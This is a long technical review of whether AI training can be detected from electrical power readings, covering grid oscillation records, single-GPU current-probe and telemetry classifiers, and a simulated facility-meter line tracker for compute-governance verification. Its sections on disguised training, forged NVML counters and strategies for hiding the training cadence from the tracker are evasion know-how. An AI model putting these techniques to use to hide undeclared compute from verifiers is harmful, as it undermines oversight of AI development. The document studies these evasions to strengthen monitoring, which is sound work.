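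During the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B, power fluctuated rapidly, with occasional periods of low activity. The researchers attribute this pattern to the job alternating between calculation and communication, including transfers between the GPUs and the servers' main memory. They don't describe a long, steady phase near the end like the one Ko and Zhu report. The job updated only a small set of added weights and moved the model's weights, gradients and other training state from the GPUs to main memory. A frontier developer would probably organize its training differently, so these dips may not be typical of large runs.

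The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator. With 16 servers, total power peaked at about 48 kilowatts and fell as low as about 12, a drop of 75 percent. The widest swings occurred while the program was testing the model by generating images, which is inference even though it was part of a training job. A deep power swing during a training run can therefore come from work other than the training steps.

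### How inference differs

A language model processes a user's request in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic at once. Then it generates the answer one token at a time. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey, explains that memory speed usually limits the second phase, because the chip must read all the model's weights for each new token. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes power during token generation as flat, and below the chip's power limit for the type of model it studied.

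A busy server handles many requests together in a changing batch, processing some users' prompts while it generates answers for others. The software's scheduling rules affect the power trace. In three trials reported in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), splitting long prompts into chunks reduced the rate of power change on one server by about 35 percent on average. When requests arrived at random times, the server stayed near its maximum power for long periods and had few deep dips.

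Vercellino and colleagues measured inference with Llama 3 70B on one server. Power rose with the number of requests and leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 prompts a second. That is about 80 percent of the combined rating of the server's GPUs and processors, so inference isn't necessarily the small, low-power load that Ko and Zhu assume. Power also dropped suddenly at times, so a single drop doesn't show that a server was training.

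Training and inference differ more clearly when many servers share a meter. During inference, the GPUs that run one copy of a model may work in step, but separate copies answer different users, so their power fluctuations should partly cancel. Patel and colleagues, whose work Vercellino and colleagues summarize, measured cloud systems and found that training left only about 3 percent of the power allowance unused at its peaks, compared with about 21 percent for inference. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but those peaks seldom coincided.

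Inference demand usually follows users' daily schedules. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1-megawatt inference site using request patterns published by Microsoft. Load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower on weekends. When the site averaged 80 percent utilization, this pattern was weaker because the servers were often already full.

Like inference, training can produce a daily pattern. The researchers also simulated a 10-megawatt site that ran only training and fine-tuning jobs, using job records from the Shanghai AI Lab. Its load tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m., because people submitted more jobs during the day. A research cluster with many short jobs might follow this pattern, but a single run that lasts for weeks would not.

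### Oscillations recorded on the grid

The best public measurements taken outside a data center come from Dominion Energy, an electric utility in Virginia. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, investigated swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line in July 2025. The swings repeated at 0.4 Hz and had harmonics. They became noticeable just after another line went out of service, so they first looked like a sign of grid instability.

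The researchers traced the swings to one of two supply points at a data center rated at 100 megawatts. Recordings from earlier that day showed the same pattern, so the outage had not started it. The outage had redirected the power onto a single line and made the existing swings easier to see.

In about a year of the utility's recordings from that supply point, the cadence changed several times. It was 0.7 Hz from mid-June to early September 2024 and never returned to that value. The 0.4 Hz pattern appeared almost a year after the site began drawing power. The most common cadence was 0.2 Hz. Each pattern lasted at least several days, as might happen if the operator were running a series of long jobs.

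This is strong evidence that a regular computing load can remain visible at a substation after passing through a real site's electrical equipment. It doesn't prove that the load came from training, because the paper doesn't identify the jobs. Only the 0.7 Hz pattern falls within Ko and Zhu's range for training. The 0.2 Hz pattern is outside both that range and their fine-tuning range, but its 5-second period is close to the 6-second step in the earlier example.

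The size of the swing is also ambiguous. The swing of 10 to 15 megawatts is 10 to 15 percent of the site's rating, close to the 12 percent expected at the grid connection if all the GPUs cut their power by 30 percent. A deeper cut in a smaller group of GPUs would give the same reading.

Other grid organizations report larger changes, but without public recordings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, warned that a large data center's demand could fall by 300 megawatts in moments at the end of a training phase and then rise again just as suddenly (E&E News, *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*). By the ratios in the table of meter locations, a drop that large would require nearly all the GPUs at a site of about 900 megawatts to stop together. Slides from NASPI (2026), a group concerned with synchronized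 grid measurements, list possible oscillations at 0.1 to 1 Hz and 5 to 59 Hz.

PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) finds that phasor measurement units, the synchronized sensors many utilities use, work well for slow oscillations but represent fast ones less accurately. A unit that reports 30 times a second can't correctly show oscillations above 15 Hz, and its internal filters may weaken signals below that limit. That reporting rate is still fast enough to record the cadence of most training steps.

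Some sudden changes in power draw are unrelated to computation. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused many data centers to switch to backup power. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts the lost load at roughly 3,000 megawatts. A meter at the grid connection would have recorded an abrupt drop even if every server kept running. Power electronics can also oscillate on their own when their connection to the grid is weak. Mishra and colleagues had seen this kind of oscillation before, which is partly why they first suspected instability in 2025.

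### What operators have not published

A verifier would learn most from a power recording taken at a large facility's meter, together with a log of the jobs running at the time. No such recording appears to be public. The production trace from Choukse and colleagues is the closest, but it lacks a detailed job log. Vercellino and colleagues describe a published trace from a group of large cloud companies, which is apparently the same one. They say it is only a few minutes long and is scaled, so readers can't see the actual megawatts.

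Large cloud companies consider their facilities' power loads commercially sensitive and rarely release them. Companies that rent data-center space to others often can't see in detail what their tenants' servers are doing. Several public datasets describe workloads but lack detailed power measurements, including Microsoft's records of more than 44 million inference requests over nine days and the Shanghai AI Lab's records of 880,000 jobs over six months.

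Vercellino and colleagues have published power recordings of known jobs, but their largest experiments used 64 GPUs, while Meta's largest Llama 3 run used up to 16,384. Researchers testing automatic classification can label every job on a single GPU, but they must then show that their results hold when thousands of chips share a meter.

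## Laboratory tests that classify the workload on a single GPU

Two studies tested whether software can recognize training from physical readings of individual chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current in one GPU's supply cable and separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' own sensors and separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. In both studies the researchers chose what ran and had separate readings for each chip, but a verifier with a rack or facility meter has neither advantage.

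### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the auxiliary power cable of an NVIDIA H200 NVL. An instrument took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The coil responds only to changes in current and is designed for changes faster than 34 Hz. The readings therefore show how the chip's demand fluctuates but not how much energy it uses, so a verifier couldn't use them to estimate FLOP from energy.

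The chip ran 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights. Each model ran in four ways: inference, training of all its weights, training of a small set of added weights, and training that processed several batches before each update. Ten recordings of each combination gave 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip, brought the total to 930.

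The classifier is a pair of random forests. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which makes a series of comparisons and then votes. The first forest decides whether a recording shows AI work. If it does, the second decides between training and inference. Both use 30 features of the recording, of which 22 describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies and eight describe changes over time, such as how often the chip goes quiet. None depends on the overall size of the signal, so the classifier can't just learn that training draws more current.

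To test the classifier, the researchers divided the models into five groups, fitted the forests to four and scored them on the fifth, then rotated the groups. Each test therefore used only models left out of the fitting. Accuracy averaged 96.6 percent, or about 32 errors in 930 recordings. Labeling every recording as training would have been 54.8 percent accurate.

The study also reports a macro F1 score of 0.955. For each class:

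F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recordings given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of a class's recordings that the classifier labels correctly. The macro score weights the three classes equally, regardless of how many recordings each has. Here it is slightly lower than the accuracy, which suggests the classifier does somewhat worse on the two smaller classes, inference and non-AI work. Inference labeled as training would be a false alarm.

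The researchers adjusted three of the models' settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete update of the weights, which made the test easier. A step in a large run can take about six seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update, but a longer recording would fix this. The inference recordings contained only prompt processing, which closely resembles the first part of a training step, and none of the token-by-token generation that takes up much of a real service's time.

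### The optimizer update as a mark of training

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the *optimizer update* is the clearest mark of training on a single GPU. The optimizer is the part of a training program that decides how far to move each weight. During the update, the chip reads the weights and their gradients from memory, does a little arithmetic on each and writes the new weights back. Memory speed probably limits this phase, which leaves the arithmetic units waiting and makes the current quieter than during the rest of the step. A single GPU has no direct equivalent of the dip that makes training visible at a substation, because it doesn't have to wait for results from other chips.

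Inference has no such phase because it doesn't change the weights. It also has no backward pass, but that difference is less distinctive because the current stays fairly level in both the forward and backward passes.

These differences are slow by the standards of the instrument. In every phase, less than 1.5 percent of the signal's power lay above 20,000 Hz, and the phases differed most below 200 Hz. The researchers could therefore discard most of the readings without losing much accuracy:

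| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The slowest rate did better than the next slowest, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance. A much cheaper instrument would probably work nearly as well on a single chip.

The table can't be extrapolated to a retrofitted rack or facility meter, though. Even 38,000 readings a second is nearly 4,000 times the ten a second that Kimpson and colleagues expect from those meters. A meter that slow can only represent fluctuations below 5 Hz, whereas the coil is designed to measure those above 34 Hz. The coil can still detect a slow rhythm from the way the fast fluctuations grow and shrink, but most of the 30 features couldn't be computed from the slower meter's readings.

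### Nine on-chip counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters once a second through NVML, NVIDIA's standard monitoring software. The counters measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the job.

The researchers collected 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of NVIDIA GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Some runs used servers with eight GPUs. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised the workload. Their software calculated 166 features from each stretch of readings, and a random forest of 400 trees used those features to classify the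 workload.

#### What the 98.2 percent describes

The headline accuracy is for deciding whether a 30-second window showed training. The researchers randomly divided the runs into five groups, fitted the classifier to four and tested it on the fifth. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, but the classifier could have been fitted to other runs of the same program. The accuracy therefore mostly measures how well it recognizes new runs of familiar programs, which is easier than recognizing models it has never seen.

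Rahman and Tajdari introduce the 98.2 percent result as a baseline without disguises. But it covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs in the collection were undisguised, so it must include at least 413 disguised runs. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the same figure as the average for disguises that the classifier had not seen. The telemetry study reports 95.2 percent for that test, or 92.2 percent after including cases in which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

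| | Current probe | On-chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Current in one supply cable | Nine counters per chip |
| Readings per second | About 10 million | 1 |
| Length of each observation | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Hardware | One H200 NVL | Nine NVIDIA GPU types |
| Classes | Training, inference, non-AI | Training or not |
| Kept out of the examples | All recordings of the tested models | The tested runs |
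| Accuracy | 97% | 98.2% |

The two accuracies are answers to different questions, so the difference of about one point doesn't show that telemetry is better.

#### False alarms over a day

In the 98.2 percent test, the classifier recognized 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. A day contains 2,880 30-second windows, so at that rate a chip that did no training would produce about 88 false flags a day.

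Suppose that 1 percent of a facility's windows contain training. Of every 10,000 windows, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303, so about three in four flags would be false. A verifier could filter out isolated errors by waiting for several flags in a row before investigating, but that wouldn't help an operator whose ordinary work the classifier consistently misclassifies as training. Raising the threshold for a flag would also reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training.

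A simpler rule based on the ratio of arithmetic to data moved would do worse. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, most of them inference, and in 101 of them (35 percent) the ratio fell within the range for training. The researchers therefore look for patterns over time.

They also argue that energy measurements will remain useful even if evasion methods improve, because training uses about three times as much computation per token as inference. This argument works when the number of tokens is known, but a verifier usually doesn't know it. An inference job that processes three times as many tokens as a training job could use the same energy.

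### Detection of disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings using four ways of disguising training as inference. They fitted the classifier to examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each disguise in turn. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. For the remaining disguise, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate was 48 to 88 percent.

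They then added a rule that searches for a single optimizer update instead of averaging over the whole recording, which raised detection in the hardest case to at least 98 percent. But they designed the rule for the disguise that had defeated their classifier, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect training under a new disguise. Although they set its threshold so that it flagged no additional inference or non-AI recordings in their collection, the rule did add false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

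Unfamiliar disguises gave the classifier more trouble than unfamiliar models. When it had examples of all four disguises but none of the tested model, it detected every instance of three disguises and 86 to 100 percent of the fourth, even without the extra rule.

Disguising the work also reduced training throughput, by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which the study reports a slowdown. Processing the same amount of training data would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a state might accept a 20 percent slowdown, which is less than the smallest loss measured here. But these figures are for four particular disguises, and someone may find one that slows training less. Gargiulo and Kulp list that search as future work.

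Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, adding the new examples to the classifier's training data after each round. The final classifier detected every family included in its training data. When they withheld one family at a time from training, the detection rate for the withheld family was below 90 percent for five of the 20, with a low of about 43 percent. On servers with several GPUs, the detection rate was at least 99.6 percent for every family tested.

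Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes evasion substantially harder, because their hardest case had a higher detection rate than the telemetry study's, from a shorter recording. The comparison is weak because the studies used different models and hardware, and because the telemetry study's hardest case came from evaders who could inspect an earlier classifier. The probe study doesn't report giving anyone that advantage. Neither study shows what would happen if a well-funded operator kept adapting to the final classifier.

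### Nine readings from the operator or one from the verifier

On-chip telemetry gives the verifier much more information than a coil does, and it doesn't require installing anything on the cable. Memory use and data traffic can help identify a job whose power draw is ambiguous. However, the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host computer with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in log that would reveal tampering.

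A better classifier can't correct false input. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections that the verifier would need in addition to their software:

- a way to read the counters that the operator can't alter
- a signed channel that prevents anyone from substituting or replaying old readings
- a secure startup process that prevents the operator from replacing the monitoring program

These conditions are easier to meet when a cloud company monitors its own customers, because the customer controls the programs on the rented chips but the company controls the host computer and the hardware. If the data center's operator is the party under inspection, it controls all three.

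Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid using the counters. Their method sends calculations of known difficulty to a GPU and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with other work. This can give evidence of activity without trusted sensors, but the calculations use power and chip time, and a delay alone doesn't show whether the other work was training.

An external probe provides only one kind of reading, but the verifier can own the instrument. The operator can then alter the reading only by changing what the chip physically does, which reduces performance, and not by editing a log. But the verifier needs physical access to the servers and, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge, probably a continuous presence at the site. Someone also has to protect the probe and its data connection from tampering.

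Rahman and Tajdari combined the two approaches by attaching a smart plug to a desktop computer and comparing the plug's readings with the GPU's reported power during 49 workloads. For ordinary workloads, wall power was about 0.97 times the reported GPU power plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. During several disguised workloads, the gap rose to between 180 and 230 watts because of extra activity in the computer's main processor, which the GPU counters don't record. An external meter can check the power counter and reveal activity elsewhere in the machine, but it can't check memory use or most of the other counters.

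According to Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for follow-up work to the telemetry study, an evader could falsify NVML readings. The planned test machine has six GPUs and external sensors, including microphones, a thermal camera, magnetic sensors and a Rogowski coil.

Fast probes can also expose details of the model. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attacks that used power readings to infer a model's architecture, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite other attacks that used physical signals to recover weights. An operator therefore has a legitimate reason to object to unrestricted recording.

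### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

A verifier can also work without examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests Scher and Thiergart's baseline proposal on an H200 NVL with the same type of coil, using 23.4 hours of recordings. Its software learned only from examples of the declared work: prompt processing, token generation and an idle chip.

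The classifier flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows, including those the researcher had disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, so the data are consistent with a rate as high as about six false alarms an hour while the chip is serving users.

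An alarm from this system means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. That suits an agreement that requires operators to declare every workload, but it would be a nuisance in a facility that often takes on new jobs.

The results also depend on how the baseline is recorded. With a baseline of short recordings from a single day, the software flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. With the full baseline, recorded on several days, it flagged only 5 of 850 windows of token generation over five days. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart's question about stability, although they were concerned with months of software updates. If the baseline omits a declared job, the monitor may raise constant alarms whenever that job runs. Other faults in the baseline can make the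 monitor miss training without any warning, so inspectors have to supervise the recording and periodically test the monitor with known training.

The same research independently tested Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. A version rebuilt from their published recordings, with a lower sampling rate and slightly fewer features, was 90.8 percent accurate instead of 97 percent. The researcher then applied two rebuilt versions to his own recordings of a small language model. Both identified all the undisguised training. The version fitted only to ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of prompt processing as training and completely missed one disguised training run. The version fitted to both ordinary work and disguised examples caught that run but flagged all prompt processing as training.

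The rebuilt classifiers aren't exact copies, and differences in the recording equipment may explain some of the errors. But a classifier that labels every instance of an ordinary inference task as training would be unusable at a site that serves a language model. A high score on unseen models from one collection doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate on another developer's software.

### Other chips and whole racks

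Results on other NVIDIA chips are encouraging. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent for ordinary workloads. The classifier was less reliable when fitted to a single type. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent from one data-center GPU to another, but often fell below 50 percent from a consumer GPU to a data-center GPU. A verifier would therefore want examples from several types of data-center GPU.

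No such test covers Huawei's Ascend chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. *HAWC-Leak* (2026) used fine-grained power readings to identify workloads on a different kind of accelerator and reports 100 percent accuracy. That experiment used a small test board with one workload active at a time, so it supports the general principle that power readings can reveal an accelerator's workload more than it supports any particular accuracy at a data center.

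The kind of model also affects the classification. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fitted a classifier only to training runs of Llama language models. Training of Qwen, another family of language models, looked similar to those runs, while inference and the training of an image classifier looked clearly different. BERT, an older type of language model with a different training task, fell near the classifier's boundary. Training doesn't have one universal power pattern, and a classifier fitted to today's language models could fail to recognize a new training method.

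It is harder to judge whether results from a single chip would hold for a rack, because none of these experiments tested a single sensor on a power supply shared by several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari used servers with up to eight GPUs, but their software read each GPU's counters separately. The probe experiments placed one coil on one GPU.

A simple calculation suggests that the classifier would need new examples. Suppose many chips run the same synchronous job, but the timing of their power changes differs randomly by a typical amount σ. The fraction of a fluctuation at frequency f that survives when their power is added is:

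exp(−(2πfσ)² / 2)

If σ is 1 millisecond, almost all of a 1 Hz fluctuation remains, but only about 45 percent of a 200 Hz one does. At 1,000 Hz the regular part cancels almost completely, leaving a random remainder that, in a rack of 72 chips, would be about 12 percent of the perfectly aligned signal. The rack's fluctuations would therefore be distributed across frequencies differently from a single chip's, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier relies mostly on that distribution.

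Synchronization also strengthens the slow rhythm of the training steps, so a rack meter might detect training even where the single-chip classifier fails. It would have to use a different signal, and the 97 percent accuracy wouldn't carry over. Researchers could begin to test this with the *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* from NLR, a US national laboratory. It records training and inference at five or ten readings a second, close to the rate a verifier's meter might provide.

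## Simulated tests of detecting training at the facility meter

Nobody appears to have published a test that detects training from a single meter on a real AI facility. The closest work is a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They generated artificial meter readings for a data center and wrote software that searches them for the repeating steps of a training run. From five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96 percent of the runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

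### The two hypotheses and the simulated load

The software has to determine whether a recording comes from a facility running the inference it declared or from one where a large training run has replaced that inference. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs run in the background. The main job gets 90 percent of the peak power, and each group of small jobs gets 5 percent. Because both cases include some training, the test measures only whether the software can tell if the main job is training.

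Each recording lasts 300 seconds and contains 20 readings a second. Training follows the load model of Ko and Zhu, with a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. That model doesn't cover inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built an inference model with a steady load, random fluctuations at all frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz, and a short burst of power whenever a new prompt arrives.

The researchers deliberately made the simulated inference load noisy. It fluctuates more than training does at the frequencies the software searches, but its fluctuations don't concentrate at any one frequency. The simulation also treats all the inference as a single service. With 100 independent copies of a model, the fluctuations would be about a tenth as large relative to the total load, which should make inference easier to recognize. But the researchers chose the size of the fluctuations themselves and have not checked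 the simulated inference load against measured power.

### Why the cadence drifts

The random differences between steps in Ko and Zhu's model leave the average cadence unchanged. The simulation adds longer-lasting changes in cadence, because one overheating GPU, busy processor or congested network link can slow the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of production clusters that found such faults can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A 20 percent cut would lower a cadence of 1 Hz to 0.8 Hz.

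The simulation represents this drift as:

g_i − 1 = 0.98 × (g_(i−1) − 1) + ε_i

Here g_i is the cadence at step i divided by its normal value, and ε_i is a small random change. The factor of 0.98 pulls the cadence back toward normal over roughly 50 steps. The researchers tested typical drifts from zero to 1.5 Hz, the upper end being far more than the reported faults would cause.

### Tracking a line that moves

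In a frequency spectrum, a regular swing in power appears as a narrow peak, or *line*. If the rate of the swing drifts, the line moves and the software has to follow it. Engineers developed a method for this in passive sonar, and astronomers later adopted it. *Hidden Markov model tracking of continuous gravitational waves from a neutron star* (2016) uses the method to search for the signal of a star whose spin rate wanders.

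The detector works as follows:

1. **Divide the recording into frames.** The software subtracts the average power and cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds. A new frame starts every 8 seconds, so each overlaps the next by half.
2. **Compute a spectrum for each frame.** A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz, or 0.0625 Hz, apart. The software searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, a range that contains 23 of these frequency bins.
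3. **Normalize each spectrum.** The software divides the power in each bin by the median of the 23 bins and takes the natural logarithm. A bin at the median gets 0, and a bin with ten times the median power gets 2.3. This step prevents a general rise in power from looking like a line.
4. **Find the best path.** A path consists of one bin from each frame. Its total is the sum of those bins' values, minus 1 for every bin it moves up or down between frames.

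The score of the recording is the best path's total divided by the number of frames:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, k_j is the bin that the path uses in frame j, L is the normalized value from step 3, and λ is the penalty for moving one bin, which is 1 throughout the study. The maximum is over all possible paths.

A made-up example with three bins and four frames shows how the search works. Each cell gives the bin's normalized value, followed in parentheses by the best total for any path that ends there.

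| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.4 (1.2) | 2.6 (5.8) | 2.9 (8.7) |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 (0.5) | 2.4 (4.2) | 1.2 (5.4) | 0.6 (6.0) |
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.8 (2.8) | 0.9 (3.7) | 0.2 (3.9) | −0.3 (4.1) |

In frame 2, a path that stays in the middle bin arrives with 0.5. A path from the bottom bin arrives with 2.8 minus the penalty of 1, or 1.8, which is better. Adding the cell's value of 2.4 gives 4.2. By frame 4, the highest total is 8.7, for a path that starts at 0.875 Hz and moves up one bin twice. Its score is 8.7 / 4, or about 2.2. The best path that stays at one frequency has a total of 6.0 and a score of 1.5.

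This procedure is a form of *dynamic programming*. The software keeps only the best total for each cell, so it never has to list all the paths. A full recording has 23^36, or about 10^49, possible paths, but finding the best one takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

Every recording has a best path, even if it contains only noise, because the search picks whichever bins happen to be high. The verifier therefore needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, the score that only 1 percent of simulated inference recordings exceed. Their example inference recording scored 0.73.

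### Detection when the operator isn't hiding

The researchers scored 200 training recordings at each level of drift and compared the tracker with a simpler test that computes one averaged spectrum for the whole recording and looks for a tall peak.

| Typical drift in cadence | Detected by the line tracker | Detected by the fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
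| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker still detected 99 percent of runs at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. The simpler test fails because a moving line spreads its power over many frequencies, leaving no tall peak. Another standard test requires the swing to stay in phase for the full five minutes. It never detected more than 3 percent of runs, even without drift, because random differences between steps put the swing out of phase.

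To find out how much detection could improve, the researchers built a nearly optimal test from the average spectra of the simulated loads. It detected every run at every level of drift. A verifier at a real facility would not know these spectra and so could not use the test. Its perfect score also suggests that the two simulated loads are easy to tell apart, which may not be true of real loads.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is approximate because the researchers set each threshold using only 200 inference recordings, at most two of which could exceed it. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent. The tracker's advantage over the simpler tests is large enough that this uncertainty doesn't matter much for the comparison.

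A more serious limitation is that the tracker doesn't search below 0.3 Hz. This excludes the cadence of about 0.17 Hz in the earlier example with 405 billion weights, and the 0.2 Hz cadence most common in Dominion Energy's substation recordings. Some of their harmonics would fall inside the search range, but the study didn't test whether the tracker would find them. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.17 Hz, a 16-second frame contains fewer than three cycles, while a one-minute frame contains ten. But longer frames make it harder to follow a cadence that changes quickly.

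### The slowest meter that would work

The tracker needs a meter that reports at least twice a second and averages each reading over no more than half a second. These limits come from how sampling and averaging affect a swing of about 1 Hz.

A meter that takes f_s readings a second can correctly show fluctuations only up to f_s / 2. Faster fluctuations appear at a false, lower frequency, an effect known as aliasing. Covering the whole search range without aliasing would take 3.4 readings a second, but two are enough in the simulation because the tracker still detects the cadence at its false frequency. For example, a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. If the meter has a sharp filter that removes fluctuations above f_s / 2, the 1.3 Hz swing disappears and the verifier needs 3.4 readings a second.

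At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. At that rate, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz, outside the search range. Only cadences between 0.5 and 0.7 Hz or between 1.3 and 1.5 Hz appear inside the range. These make up 40 percent of the simulated cadences, which probably explains why the tracker still found some runs. At one reading every two seconds, the tracker did no better than chance.

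Averaging weakens the swing even when the meter reports often. If each reading is an average over τ seconds, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains is:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging over a one-second window removes a 1 Hz swing completely, because each average covers exactly one full cycle and the high and low parts cancel. The table shows the formula's results at three cadences and the tracker's detection rate at 20 readings a second.

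| Averaging window | 0.5 Hz swing remaining | 1 Hz swing remaining | 1.5 Hz swing remaining | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% | 32% |

Equipment between the chips and the meter may also weaken certain frequencies. In simulations, equipment that removed half of the swing near the cadence reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. Equipment that removed 90 percent or more of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent. The verifier can choose the meter but not this equipment, and so would have to measure its effect at each site.

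The retrofitted meters that Kimpson and colleagues have in mind report about ten times a second and would easily meet the requirement, but ordinary utility meters would not. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, cites a definition under which an "advanced" meter need only record usage hourly and report it daily. Even a meter that took a reading every half hour would be 3,600 times slower than the required minimum, and averaging over each half hour would shrink a 1 Hz swing to less than 0.02 percent of its original size.

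Inferring training from such data therefore calls for caution. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analyzed half-hourly records from 96 data-center sites in and around London and the southeast of England. From November 2025, the largest sites had jagged, elevated load, which the article attributed to training on newly installed NVIDIA Blackwell chips. The timing fits the opening of a large cluster in Surrey, but the records can't show whether the load came from training or heavy inference. They also give each site's load as a share of its booked capacity, so a change in the booking can change the figure.

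Faster instruments are becoming more common at large sites for reasons unrelated to detecting training. An alert from NERC (2026) lists fault recording or other instrumentation among the actions the industry should take on computing loads. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a consultancy's summary of an earlier notice, mentions phasor measurement units and digital fault recorders. A phasor measurement unit that reports 30 times a second is fast enough for the tracker. A fault recorder might not help if it saves data only around disturbances. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* describes the recorders in the draft alert as a way to assess data centers during grid disturbances. The utility would own these instruments, so the verifier would need access to the data and a reason to trust it.

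### Detection when the operator is hiding

The researchers also simulated an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications, but can't tamper with the meter. They tested eight strategies for hiding the training cadence at different strengths, 46 settings in all. The tracker detected training in at least 95 percent of five-minute windows in 43 of the settings. But seven of the eight strategies hid a large share of windows from the fixed-frequency tests, and one hid 88 percent without slowing the training.

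Two of the three settings that gave the tracker trouble hid 12 and 24 percent of windows, but measurements on an A100 showed that each token would take 375 and 159 percent longer to process, respectively. The third setting hid 55 percent of windows without reducing throughput. The researchers separately tried a variant of it that hid 73 percent, also with no expected loss of throughput.

These last two approaches make training less effective instead of slower. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, repeating each experiment three times. They asked how much less data ordinary training would have needed to reach the same result.

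| Windows hidden from the tracker | Extra compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 55% | 267% |
| 73% | 93% |

The approach that hid more also required less extra computation. Adjusting the training settings separately for the hidden and ordinary runs reduced that extra computation only from 93 to 81 percent. If the 93 percent figure held at a larger scale, a run that would normally take 10^26 operations would need 1.93 × 10^26. It would take nearly twice as long on the same chips, and the meter would record nearly twice the energy.

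It is uncertain whether the figure holds. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 13,500 times as many weights as the test model. Theory isn't yet a reliable way to extrapolate, because a formula predicted an overhead of 163 percent for the approach whose actual overhead was 267 percent. An operator with a large research team might also find an approach with lower overhead than those in the study.

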